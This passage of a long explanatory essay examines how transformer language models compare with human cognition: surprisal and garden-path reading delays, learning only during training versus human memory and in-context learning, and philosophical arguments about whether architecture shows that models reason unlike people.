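Suppose a reader gives the usual structure a probability of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05. If "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 under the usual structure and 0.02 under the correct one, its overall probability is about 0.0011, or 9.8 bits of surprisal. A reader who has dropped the correct structure gives "remained" a probability of 0.0001, or 13.3 bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, dropping the structure adds only 7 milliseconds to the reading time.

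Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit grammatical structures and keep only the most probable ones, from 1 to 1,000 at a time. The models generally predicted the longest delay when they kept between 2 and 10 structures, but it was still much shorter than people's. The predicted delay was also far too short when the researchers kept only structures with the wrong interpretation. On ordinary sentences, the models fitted reading times better when they kept more structures. So a fixed limit on the number of structures can't explain reading times for both kinds of sentence.

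### Training on the delays themselves

Huang's team and others have concluded that surprisal can't explain garden-path delays. But the problem could instead be the models' probabilities. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tested whether different probabilities would be enough to explain the delays. They trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences, adjusting its weights so that its surprisal would predict the time people had spent on each word. They used words outside the difficult region to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. Training could have improved the predictions just by lowering the surprisal of those words, which raises the estimate, so the researchers penalised changes in it.

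The table shows how much of the human delay the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after "remained". The test sentences used different ambiguous verbs from the training sentences, and different words in the difficult region.

| Kind of sentence | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | 7 | 73 |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm. | 19 | 83 |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | 15 | 73 |

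A model trained on only the first kind also predicted longer delays for the other two. After the training, the model matched human reading of ordinary texts better, but it predicted the words in those texts less well. As a check, the researchers tried the same method on clauses such as "the reporter that the senator attacked", whose difficulty many psychologists attribute to memory. The best model captured only 22% of that effect, so the method can't reproduce every delay, at least with so little training data.

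The experiment shows that a transformer can assign probabilities that account for most of the garden-path delay, but not that people have such probabilities, because the model learned them from the delays it was supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues also worry that, without limits on how researchers may train a model, no reading time could refute surprisal theory. They suggest limiting the training text to the amount a person encounters, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing structures.

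### Architecture, training text or measure?

Several of these experiments change one factor and keep others fixed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training text | Design, size and order of the text | Most models fit English reading best after about two billion tokens |
| Size | Training text and general design | Larger Pythia models fit worse only after long training; in Chinese the direction depends on the dataset |
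| Layer | Trained model and human data | Earlier layers usually fit fast reading better |
| Human task | Stories and models | Early layers fit key presses, and late layers fit Maze choices |
| Training goal | Design and size | The predicted share of the garden-path delay rises from 7–19% to 73–83% |

For ordinary English text, the best-supported cause of the reversal is therefore training past the point where a model's predictions best match human reading, and the mismatch is worse in larger models. Using the last layer's prediction as the measure also contributes, because it draws on more context and knowledge than people seem to use in a quick first look at a word. The reversal is evidence that the words people find difficult aren't always the ones that large models give a low probability in their final predictions. It doesn't show that a transformer can't reproduce human delays, or that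 people and models use different procedures.

The evidence that the transformer's architecture causes the mismatch is weaker. When Merkx and Frank trained small networks on the same text, transformers matched key-press times better than recurrent networks did. Some limits on memory improve the fit, although others make it worse. Michaelov and Levy report that no one has yet found an effect of architecture on the reversal.

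Other architectures also underestimate how hard some sentences are for people to read. In *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026), 475 people read sentences such as "The violinist leaves the stage". They spent 490 milliseconds on the verb when it came directly after its subject, 512 when "in the large orchestra" came between them, and 583 when "that the conductor followed" did. Both phrases have four words, so distance alone doesn't explain why the second slowed readers more. N-gram models, state-space models and transformers of different sizes all underestimated the extra reading time when a phrase separated subject and verb, so the transformer's easy access to earlier words can't be the only reason for the mismatch.

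The amount of training text doesn't explain the garden-path gap either. Timkey and colleagues' models learned from at most 100 million words, chosen to resemble what a child encounters, and still predicted delays that were far too small. People may have expectations that these models don't learn from ordinary text, or they may need extra time to repair a wrong interpretation. Eye movements in an earlier study by Timkey's team support the second possibility. Surprisal could account for the delay when readers didn't go back to reread, but it greatly underestimated how often the difficult word made them go back.

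## What follows from learning only during training?

People remember some of what they read and hear, so each conversation can build on earlier ones. A language model's weights don't change while it is in use, and nothing in the model itself carries over between separate calls. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static.

### One new fact

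Suppose a user writes "My sister Ana is allergic to walnuts" and then asks for a birthday cake recipe. The model can use this fact because it is in the context window, so it suggests a cake without nuts. The next day, the user opens a new conversation and asks for a biscuit recipe for Ana. The weights haven't changed and the new context window doesn't include the allergy, so the model may well suggest walnut biscuits, unless software saved the fact and added it to the new conversation's text.

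A friend who heard about the allergy once would probably remember it the next day. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, this takes two kinds of learning. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores the particular conversation. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes some of the evidence, which is that cells in an animal's hippocampus fire in a pattern that depends on where it is as it moves around, and the same pattern recurs faster during rest and sleep. The theory is that this replay trains the neocortex.

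Brain scans of adults who had learned new words support the division. In *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems*, naming a newly learned item involved both the hippocampus and the areas that support established vocabulary. When people named items faster, the language areas were more active and the areas for memories of events were less active.

The theory has critics. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there isn't enough evidence for two systems that differ in speed and stability. According to *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows, and some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking* proposes an intermediate form of memory, in which temporary changes in many small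 synapses hold information for minutes to hours, long enough to follow a lecture. In all of these accounts, a new experience can change the brain's connections, while a conversation never changes a deployed model's weights.

### The comparison with amnesia

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories but keep old ones. The most famous patient was Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and remembered his childhood, but he soon forgot people he had just met. A model can likewise use its training and the present conversation, but the conversation doesn't add to what it learned in training.

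In one respect, though, a model learns less than H.M. did. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. According to *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks*, damage to the hippocampus spares this kind of motor learning, as well as perceptual learning and priming, in which an earlier encounter with something makes it easier to process. A model with frozen weights can handle a thousand similar spreadsheets in separate calls and be no better at the last than at the first.

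A model can keep far more new information available than H.M. could. He forgot new information soon after a distraction, while a context window can hold hundreds of pages. Damage to the hippocampus also tends to erase memories from the period before the injury, whereas the end of training erases nothing. The analogy describes the missing route into long-term memory well, but it understates how much a model can do with new information while it is in the context window.

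### Learning from examples in the prompt

The main reply to the objection that models can't learn after training is that they can learn from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6 and then gives 4, a model can answer 12 without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how attention could do this by imitating gradient descent, the method used to train the model.

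Gradient descent changes a weight in small steps that reduce the error. Here the rule to learn is $y = wx$. If we start from $w_0 = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + 0.1\sum_i (y_i - w_0x_i)\,x_i = 0.1\,(3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2) = 1.5$$

The prediction for 4 is then 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is halfway to the right answer. An attention layer without the softmax gives the same result if each $x$ is a key, each $y$ is a value and 4 is the query.

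| Example | Key ($x$) | Value ($y$) | Query × key | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The last column adds up to 60, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a prediction of 6. The layer can also subtract what the new rule already explains from each example's value, leaving 1.5 and 3. A second layer then adds 3 to the prediction, making it 9, exactly as a second step of gradient descent would. The learned rule exists only in the layers' activity, so it disappears when the prompt is removed.

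Von Oswald and colleagues trained small models of this kind on regression problems, and a single trained layer almost exactly matched the construction's prediction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one step of gradient descent is the best a single layer of this type can do on typical regression data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model can also learn to improve on plain gradient descent by rescaling its steps to suit the problems it is usually given, so it needs fewer steps.

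Whether real language models work this way is much less clear. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B and found that the two changed the model's predictions differently and were affected differently by the order of the examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent also becomes sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time. That removes the objection about order, but it isn't evidence that real models use gradient descent.

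A newer result is exact but says less about learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding context has the same effect on a prediction as changing the weights of the feedforward step. Suppose attention passes on the vector $a$ without the context and $a + \delta$ with it. If $W$ is the first weight matrix of the feedforward step, the equivalent change is

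$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$$

With single numbers, if $W = 2$, $a = 3$ and $\delta = 2$, then $\Delta W = 4/3$, and both sides equal 10. The model never computes this change. The algebra works for any context, including one with nothing to learn from. Dherin and colleagues also point out that any sequence of added changes can be written as gradient descent on some error measure. They have better evidence from small regression models, where the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real training on the same examples.

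In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to current designs and tested it on Gemma 3. When they replaced the prompt with the calculated weight changes, the model gave almost exactly the same probabilities. But they had to recalculate the changes for every token. The sentence about walnuts therefore acts like a different weight change at each word of the recipe, and generally no single change could be saved and reused exactly.

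While information is in a model's context, the model can generalise from it better than if it had learned it in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same new facts either in the prompt or through further training. After further training, models could fail at simple reversals, such as identifying a woman's child when they had learned who the child's mother was. They generalised better in some cases when the facts were in context. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that memory for particular events gives people and animals a similar advantage, because it lets them use an experience for a purpose they didn't have at the time. For example, rats that explore a maze without a reward seem to learn things that help them later.

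### Why not simply keep training?

The transformer design allows developers to update the weights after every conversation, but this is difficult because many facts share the same weights. Consider a tiny network that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights equal to 1. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and now it has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 0).

| Training | Weights afterwards | Answer to (1, 1), should be 2 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 3 |
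|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| On the new item only | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| On both items in turn | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

The network has room for both items but loses the old one if it is trained only on the new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes the same problem in a model of how people recognise speech, where teaching the trained network one new word would overwrite others. This problem is a main reason for thinking that people need a fast store as well as a slow one. The hippocampus can hold the new word while the neocortex is trained on it alongside the old ones.

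The loss can be severe in large models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. Updating only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts limited the drop to 11%, and the model learned the facts just as well.

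Further training can also fail to teach the new facts. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) trained models on passages, then asked them questions about the passages without showing the text again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
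| SEAL, in which the model writes its own practice material | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, the researchers' method | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without the self-written material | 35.7 | 36.2 |

The models learned almost nothing they could use from reading the passages in this way. Most of the improvement came from practice material that the models wrote for themselves, a process the researchers compare to dreaming. Even with the best method, the models got more than half of the questions wrong, although the answers are short phrases from the passages.

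### Notes outside the model

The simplest fix is to leave the weights unchanged and store new facts as text. *DYNA* (2026) keeps them in an external database, so the model can't forget anything it learned in training. Consumer products and agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) mostly rely on stored text too. According to *Continual Learning in Token Space*, the usual method for long tasks is to keep adding to the record until the context window is full, then have the model summarise it. The summary can omit details that matter later.

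Training a model to manage its own notes can help a great deal. *What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?* reports that StateLM, which takes notes as it reads and deletes what is no longer needed, solved 52% of a set of deep research tasks, compared with 5% for standard models. The same source describes MemoryArena, which tests whether agents can use what they learned in one session in later ones. Agents that could recall stored facts almost perfectly on ordinary memory tests failed badly on this one.

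A saved note about Ana only helps if the model uses it at the right moment. *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, tends to bring up stored notes when they aren't relevant, while Claude ignores irrelevant ones. Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. An allergy fits in one sentence, but H.M.'s skill at mirror drawing would be very hard to write down.

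### Memories that change at different speeds

Other designs let part of the network learn while it runs. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Titans, which contains a small network whose weights change as it reads. TTT-E2E, which NVIDIA describes, keeps training some of the model's weights to predict the next word of the text it is reading. In tests of a model with 3 billion weights, its predictions kept improving as the text got longer, much like those of an ordinary transformer. Neither method automatically solves the problem of Ana's biscuits. If the changing weights start from the same values for each new text, they are a compressed record of one conversation, and someone still has to decide what to keep.

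*Nested Learning* goes further by having different parts of the network update at different rates. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary transformer as a combination of two extremes, with attention that adapts to every token and feedforward weights that never change after training. Their design, Hope, puts a chain of feedforward blocks after a Titans-like memory. Some blocks update often and others rarely, so new information can pass from fast, short-lived storage to slower, more stable storage. A version called Hope-Attention uses ordinary attention in place of the Titans-like memory.

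The researchers tested whether small models could find items hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage they found.

| Model | A number | A long random code | The right one of several similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.2 | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| Titans | 75.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 78.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |
| Hope-Attention | 94.4 | 42.4 | 60.8 |

Weights that change as a model reads compress the text and can lose exact details, so they work better as an addition to attention than as a replacement for it. This compression is closer to human memory than attention is, since people remember the gist of a lecture longer than its wording.

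A second test was closer to lasting learning. Models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. When they learned both in sequence, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains, while a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched what in-context learning achieved on one language at a time. Two languages are much less than a person learns over a working life, and the researchers say catastrophic forgetting isn't solved in general. They expect any network of limited size to lose some of what it has learned when it needs room for something new.

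### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Learning only during training would matter less if models needed less text to learn. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child needs fewer than 100 million words to learn language, and that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The upper figure is a trillion words, which would take a person 100,000 years to hear at 10 million words a year.

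The BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, test how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a person encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the two main tracks, which limit the training text to 10 million and 100 million words. The best entries in the first competition used an improved transformer. On the competition's tests, which cover mainly grammar and sentence understanding, they outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving the model simple text first, as Jeffrey Elman's idea of "starting small" suggests, but this rarely helped much.

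So a transformer doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar in these tests. But the comparison with children is still unequal. Entrants in the first competition could train a model on the same text as often as they liked, while a child hears most sentences once. Children also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. A commercial model, however, also learns programming, law and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, which no child does. The competitions provide little evidence about how efficiently a model could learn that kind of knowledge, or a new job.

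### Expertise without learning on the job

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. No set of notes would be good enough, because people learn an instrument by adjusting as they practise.

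Patel (2025) added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do, since they could pick up such skills at work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that continual learning was a major gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked.

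Some people who expect faster progress think no breakthrough is needed. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make a mundane form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues instead that learning through weight changes may be closer than people assume.

The evidence since then supports parts of both views. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reported in October 2026 that AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They have also proved other results that specialists had failed to prove for decades. A system can therefore do expert work without years of learning on the job. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel changed position on timing and now expects AI to match the best human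 AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of the progress in mathematics. But developers can train for mathematics in advance, because its knowledge is mostly public and a computer can check many of its results. A new employee has to learn things that no training text contains, such as which client needs a phone call and why the last attempt at a project failed.

The objection still has force for that kind of expertise. MemoryArena's linked sessions test it more directly than mathematics does, and agents did badly on them. According to Turing Post, a 2026 survey concludes that current methods for continual learning work in limited settings but don't allow smooth learning across tasks and over time. A more decisive test would give an agent and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for several months and compare how much each improves. If the agent improved as much as the employee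 with only saved notes to rely on, that would show that frozen weights don't prevent this kind of expertise.

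## Can architecture alone show that a system does not reason like a person?

Frozen weights are one of several features that critics cite when they argue that a transformer can't reason like a person. Others are the lack of feedback loops and the lack of a carried state. These arguments have the same form:

1. Reasoning like a person requires a certain feature.
2. Transformers don't have that feature.
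3. So transformers don't reason like people.

A system that lacks some feature of the brain might still reason like a person, for either of two reasons. Reasoning may not require the feature. For example, brains may reuse the same neurons in loops to save space, not because reasoning needs loops. Or the system may achieve the same thing another way, as when a transformer writes a token and then reads it as input, which returns a result from the last layer to the first. Whether the feature is necessary also depends on what "like a person" means, because a system could give the same answers as people without it but need it to follow the same procedure.

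A cruder argument is that a model can't reason because it only multiplies matrices. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the re-description fallacy. As Klein (2025) points out in *What do Language Models Model?*, one could equally say that people only move chemicals around, and that wouldn't show that people can't reason.

### The same job in different materials

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different brain. If so, different physical systems can have the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Putnam proposed that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. In the simplest version, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a mental state is like a state of a Turing machine, and a table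 of inputs, outputs and transitions defines it. Here is such a table for a machine that sells tickets for two coins:

| Present state | What happens when a coin arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing paid | Issue nothing and change to "one coin paid" |
| One coin paid | Issue a ticket and change to "nothing paid" |

Gears, a microchip or a clerk could all follow this table, so a difference in material alone is a poor reason to deny that a system reasons like a person.

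But another machine could keep a list of every coin and issue a ticket whenever the total is even. It would sell the same tickets without ever being in the state "one coin paid". A transformer that works out a situation from the whole text, instead of carrying a state forward, is more like this second machine. Multiple realisation shows that different parts can do the same job, but not that a particular transformer does it the way people do.

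### Right answers from a lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows why it matters how a system works. Block imagines a machine that takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or computer. Programmers write down every possible one-hour conversation in which the hidden party sounds like a sensible person. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and copies out the next reply.

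The machine would answer as well as a person, but Block argues that it has no intelligence of its own. If he is right, good answers alone can't show that a system thinks.

One reply is that nobody could build a machine that memorises every sensible conversation. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a 1,000-word conversation, the machine would need to store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Stuart Shieber, who summarises the argument in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), concludes that no memorising machine could pass a real Turing test. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in how it uses language, not in its inner workings.

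Shieber's reply also applies to language models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for such a table, so it must compute most of its answers to new questions. But it could compute them in many ways besides reasoning as a person does, and its size doesn't show which one it uses.

### Systematic thought

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this is because thoughts have parts, which the mind can rearrange as a speaker rearranges words. They argue that networks of simple units have no such structure. A network could have one unit for each whole thought, and so learn to represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John".

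Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that networks can have structured representations too. Paul Smolensky developed one method, which multiplies a vector for each person by a vector for their role. With John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), lover = (1, 0) and loved = (0, 1), adding the two products gives

$$\text{John loves Mary: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Mary loves John: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

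Each row represents a person and each column represents a role. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (1, 1) for both thoughts. An early comparison, *Systematicity*, found that feedforward and simple recurrent networks generalised less than people did, and that using this kind of multiplication fixed the problem.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters reply with a dilemma. According to *Systematicity redux*, a network theory that can't explain systematic thought fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by building a language of thought out of units isn't an alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory. But the second outcome is no problem for someone who thinks transformers can reason like people, because a transformer built that way would have the language of thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn consider necessary.

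Experiments have since tested whether networks learn to recombine parts. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks on commands such as "walk twice", but showed them "jump" only on its own. The networks correctly carried out about 1% of new commands containing "jump". In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many short tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it couldn't succeed by memorising meanings. They then gave the transformer and 25 people a few examples of an invented language. The people interpreted about 81% of new instructions correctly and the transformer about 82%, and both made some of the same kinds of error.

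So a transformer can recombine parts about as well as people on such a task. Its ability came from training designed for the purpose, though, and didn't extend to some kinds of recombination it hadn't practised. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that the design doesn't explain why people are systematic, because it allows unsystematic networks as well as systematic ones. This objection applies to transformers as a theory of human thought, but it doesn't show that a trained transformer can't think systematically.

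### Lists and trees

Klein argues that transformers store information in the wrong format for human language. Klein defines a format by the operations one can perform on a structure and what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. Research in cognitive science since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s suggests that people need formats richer than a list to process grammar.

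If $X$ is a text, $X_{1:n}$ its first $n$ tokens and $T$ the model's calculation of a vector for each position, then

$$T(X_{1:n}) = T(X)_{1:n}$$

In a transformer that generates text, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it, so adding later words never changes it. Klein gives the example of "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but its vector is the same in both because the words that distinguish the two meanings come after it. Klein concludes that the residual stream has at most the structure of a list and that transformers don't process language as people do.

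Klein admits that a later position could hold a tree for all the text so far, but sees no obvious way for transformers to do this, because each position would have to hold increasingly complex structures. Transformers might do it the way ordinary computers do. A computer's memory is a numbered row of cells, and programs build trees in it by storing the number of one cell in another. Attention can also pick out a particular earlier position, as it does in the construction that fetches the right swap for the five cups. The position of "giant" could then record that "fish" is a noun, without changing the vector at "fish". A list-like format doesn't rule out trees built on top of it, although the length of the vectors limits how much each position can hold.

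Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models build such trees. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found that distances between the vectors of BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, closely reflect the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. But a vector can contain information about a tree without working like one. Klein similarly points out that a picture of a graph doesn't support the operations a graph does. A better test would be to change the grammatical information in a model's vectors and check whether the model's treatment of the words changes accordingly.

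A critic could also reply that if transformers can do so much with lists, perhaps people use lists too. Klein rejects this because the evidence for richer formats in people comes from many areas, and because such formats help a brain do more with limited energy. He calls the paper a draft and isn't fully satisfied with it, though he stands by the general argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that transformers and people use different procedures, since format belongs to the second of Marr's levels.

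### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A more sweeping argument doesn't depend on the transformer's design at all. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no method can feasibly learn humanlike behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer with perfect examples of situations and what people do in them. The engineer has to find a program $A$, below a certain size, that satisfies

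$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation that takes up to $n$ bits to describe, $B_s$ contains the behaviours people might show in it, and $B$ contains all possible behaviours. If people might show 2 of 100 possible behaviours, chance is 2%, and the program has to beat that by a margin $\varepsilon(n)$ that doesn't shrink too fast as $n$ grows. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time.

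The proof uses a different problem, in which someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. Telling the two cases apart is intractable, according to an earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara. But a fast learning method would make it possible to distinguish them quickly, by running the method on the labelled strings and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program succeeded, the first case would hold, and if it failed, the second would. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists and that AI systems are at best "decoys" that fail rigorous tests of human likeness.

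In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the labelled strings can come from any source a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is one highly structured source. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. If it applied to human behaviour, it would also show that no method can learn the easy task of telling dark images from bright ones. A learning method can also have a bias that suits its data, as image networks do.

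The objection defeats the proof, but Guerzhoy doesn't claim that humanlike behaviour is learnable. Someone might repair the proof by showing that people compute functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks this would be difficult, because people need pen and paper to carry out most complicated algorithms, and including their written steps in the data could make those algorithms easier to learn.

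Guerzhoy (2026) raises a broader objection in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*: if no physical process can feasibly produce a system with human language, then human evolution was an almost impossible accident, unless P = NP. The objection is weaker against van Rooij's team, because their theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution had no such samples to copy. Guerzhoy also finds that many sceptical arguments that seem to be about what a language model could represent are actually about what it can learn. The missing feature may therefore be something that suitable weights could provide but training hasn't.

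### Half a second of thought

The theorem that limits a single pass to TC0 can't distinguish transformers from people either, if both have to answer quickly. Feldman estimated that a person has time for about 100 dependent steps in half a second. If we treat neurons as threshold gates, which is a large simplification, the brain's quick response is also a constant-depth circuit. The same bound would then apply to people as the number of swaps grows.

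Both people and transformers can do more if they take more steps. At 5 milliseconds per step, a person can take 120,000 steps in ten minutes. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers takes about 192,000 steps, counting two per layer, if it writes 1,000 tokens before its answer. The two kinds of step aren't equivalent, but neither system has a fixed limit on steps if it can continue. Comparing one forward pass with ten minutes of human thought would therefore be unfair.

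The brain's continuing activity and a model's written tokens could still lead to different errors, but researchers can't tell from the theorem which ones, so they have to look for them in experiments.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) persuaded many readers that intelligence depends on "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent itself. Hofstadter modeled the idea on Kurt Gödel's proof, which contains a statement about numbers that can also be read as a statement about its own unprovability.

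In Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), Hofstadter said he would never have expected such depth from a network whose neurons fire in only one direction. It didn't make sense to him, but he said "that just shows that I'm naive", and that perhaps the human mind wasn't as mysterious as he had thought. The systems' behavior convinced him, because their words correspond to things in the world so consistently that he felt he had to credit them with meaning, and then with ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness.

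So Hofstadter had given up the assumption that intelligent conversation requires feedback inside the network. He may have conceded more than necessary, because although each pass through the network runs in one direction, each token it writes feeds into the next pass. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, considers this ordinary feedback rather than self-reference. He argues that nobody had to build self-reference into today's AI systems, and that they learned to talk about themselves through the same training that taught them to talk about plate tectonics.

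A follower of Hofstadter could reply that a strange loop emerges during training. Aaronson accepts that Hofstadter's book allows this, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find the idea a useful way to think about language models. The idea would be more useful if it predicted something researchers could look for inside a model, with a tool such as the Jacobian lens.

Hofstadter still applies his idea of strange loops to people. In 2025, he told Horgan in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* that it explains quite clearly what "I" and consciousness are. A feature can be necessary for a self even if intelligent conversation doesn't require it.

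### Proofs without a human prover

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test than conversation. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and that Anthropic and OpenAI then released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions that a computer can check. Three researchers also found an optimally fast, non-random way to compute the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a problem open for decades, and they say that AI generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual input.

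Aaronson describes today's leading AI systems as transformer networks. If that is right, a transformer can produce such proofs even though its weights are fixed and it has no feedback within a pass. But these systems can write long chains of thought and try many approaches, so the proofs are little evidence of what a transformer can do in a single pass.

Correct proofs also don't show that AI systems reason like mathematicians, because a proof is correct however its author found it. In principle, a program similar to Block's machine could generate every possible text and have a proof checker test each one. Finding a 10,000-character proof this way, using an alphabet of 100 symbols, could take up to 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts, so the AI systems must search far more selectively. They might select promising ideas as mathematicians do, or in some other way.

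The content of a proof gives some indication of whether a system reasons like a person. On a first look, Aaronson thought that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP compress something and then use diagonalisation, a technique that dates from the 19th century. But models learn mathematics from human texts, so we should expect familiar techniques, and a finished proof leaves out the false starts. A more informative test would give mathematicians and models the same unsolved problem and compare which approaches they try first, when they give up on them and what they try next.

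### Evidence at each of Marr's levels

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't reason like people and how researchers could measure its abilities better. What they should measure depends on the level at which a difference is supposed to matter.

| Level | What would show that a difference matters | A partial example |
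|---|---|---|
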